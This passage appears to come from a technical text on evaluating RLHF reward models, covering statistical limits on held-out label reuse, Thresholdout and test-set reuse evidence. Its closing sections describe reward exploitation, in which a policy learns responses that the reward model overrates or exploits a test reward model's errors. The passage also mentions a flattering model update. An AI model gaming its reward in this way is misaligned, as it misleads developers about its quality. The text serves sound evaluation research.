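Much of this discrepancy arose because the two tests used different conversations. In the human test, the two checkpoints wrote all the assistant's responses, while in the automatic test the policy added a single response to a conversation that other models had written. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results. Developers should therefore compare people and reward models on the same conversations, or they may mistake a change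 in the prompts for reward exploitation.

Small declines take many labels to detect. Suppose people prefer a newer checkpoint to an older one 48% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 4,900 comparisons, which cost about $6,400 at $1.30 each. Human comparisons can also reflect the labelers' biases, as they did in the user trials of the flattering GPT-4o update.

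### How choosing a winner inflates its score

Held-out labels become less trustworthy when developers use them to make choices. A reward model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 50 checkpoints tends to pick one that was lucky on those comparisons.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on this effect. For scores that are averages over n examples, the winner's expected inflation is at most

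σ · √(2I / n).

Here σ measures how much the result on a single example varies, and is at most 0.5 when each result is right or wrong. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the developer's choice and the scores on the held-out set. It measures how strongly the choice depends on chance features of that set. The proof uses the earlier inequality for the KL half of the ceiling, with I in place of the KL budget K.

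A choice among 50 checkpoints can carry at most log 50, or 3.9 nats, of information. With 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 0.5 · √(2 · 3.9 / 1,000), or 4.4 percentage points. The table shows the results of the same formula for other ways of using the 1,000 labels.

| What the developer does | Information, at most | Inflation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the checkpoint in advance | 0 nats | 0 points |
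| Picks the best of 50, when one is so good that it would win on 99% of new held-out sets | 0.09 nats | 0.7 points |
| Picks at random among the top 10 of 50 | 1.6 nats | 2.8 points |
| Picks the best of 50 | 3.9 nats | 4.4 points |
| Trains a model on the held-out labels | 693 nats | 59 points |

The last row assumes that training extracts everything the labels contain, one bit each. A limit of 59 points rules out almost nothing.

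The actual inflation is usually smaller than the limit. If all 50 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 3.6 points too high. But checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes. If they all share three quarters of the chance variation, the inflation falls to 1.8 points.

The winner can still be a good choice when its score is inflated, but the score misleads a developer who uses it to decide whether the reward model is good enough, or whether a new method beat an old one. Measuring the winner again on other data corrects this. Asghari and colleagues did this with their offline policies. They saved a checkpoint every 160 batches, chose the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, and reported its win rate on a separate 1,000.

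### The price of a reusable holdout

Inflation can be much worse when earlier results determine what a developer tries next. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare the two situations in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For k models chosen in advance and tested on n labels, the error grows on the order of √(log k / n), but a simple strategy that combines models based on their earlier scores can produce a bias on the order of √(k / n). For 50 models and 1,000 labels, these expressions equal about 6 and 22 percentage points, ignoring constants.

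In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use random data to show that reusing a held-out set can inflate its scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

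Their solution, Thresholdout, limits how much each check reveals. When the developer submits a model, the algorithm compares the model's training and held-out scores. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. With the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

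In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) describes the general principle that limiting what earlier analyses reveal about the data limits the bias in later ones.

A proven guarantee requires very many held-out labels, however. The table gives the number that standard bounds and Dwork and colleagues' theorems require if a developer wants 50 accuracy checks, all correct to within 5 points with 95% probability.

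| Method | Held-out labels | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 models chosen in advance | 1,500 | $2,000 |
| Yes-or-no answers only, ending after the third yes | 3,500 | $4,600 |
| New labels for every check | 76,000 | $99,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | 5.1 million | $6.6 million |

Buying new labels for every check would be far cheaper than meeting Thresholdout's formal requirements. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser ones.

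Thresholdout also works poorly for reward models that memorize their training labels. If a model is 99% accurate on its training labels and 72% on held-out ones, the gap exceeds the threshold at every check, so every check uses up budget. The theorem allows other reference scores, so a developer could replace training accuracy with accuracy on a second held-out set.

The yes-or-no method is more practical. It adapts another of Dwork and colleagues' algorithms, SparseValidate. The developer might ask only whether a new reward model's held-out accuracy exceeds a chosen target. With 50 questions and at most three yeses, only 20,876 sequences of answers are possible, too few to reveal much about the labels.

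*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) replaces added noise with small random samples. If each question asks whether a model ranks one randomly drawn pair correctly, 1,000 labels support about 500 questions before reuse adds much bias. Split across 50 checkpoints, that is only ten questions each, far too few to measure accuracy. The guarantee weakens gradually beyond about 500 questions.

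### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Reused test sets have been much more reliable in practice than these bounds suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old test sets corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Overfitting to the old test images should have made later gains smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

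*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants saw their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, and the other part stayed hidden until the end. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the effect of any overfitting was typically below one percentage point. The clear exceptions were competitions where the test set was very small or its two parts differed systematically.

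One reason is that models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When models are similar, a developer has fewer chances to pick one that scores well by luck.

This evidence is reassuring about using held-out labels to choose among reward models, if there are enough of them. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples. At $1.30 each, these would cost $13,000, half as much as all the training labels in the first section's example project.

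The same reassurance should not extend to a policy trained against the score. A Kaggle entrant received one number for each submission, averaged over a fixed set of examples. The policy in the example project receives 800,000 scores on individual responses, and an algorithm uses them to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy also writes the responses being scored, so training can move it toward responses that the reward model overrates. The image classifiers kept their order on new data, but in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward model's preferences ended up opposite to people's under the strongest optimization.

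Using a test reward model to choose among 50 policy checkpoints reveals at most 3.9 nats of information about that model's errors. If the developer adds the test model to the training reward, for example as part of an ensemble, the policy can learn to exploit the test model's errors too. The developer then needs separate labels for the next check.
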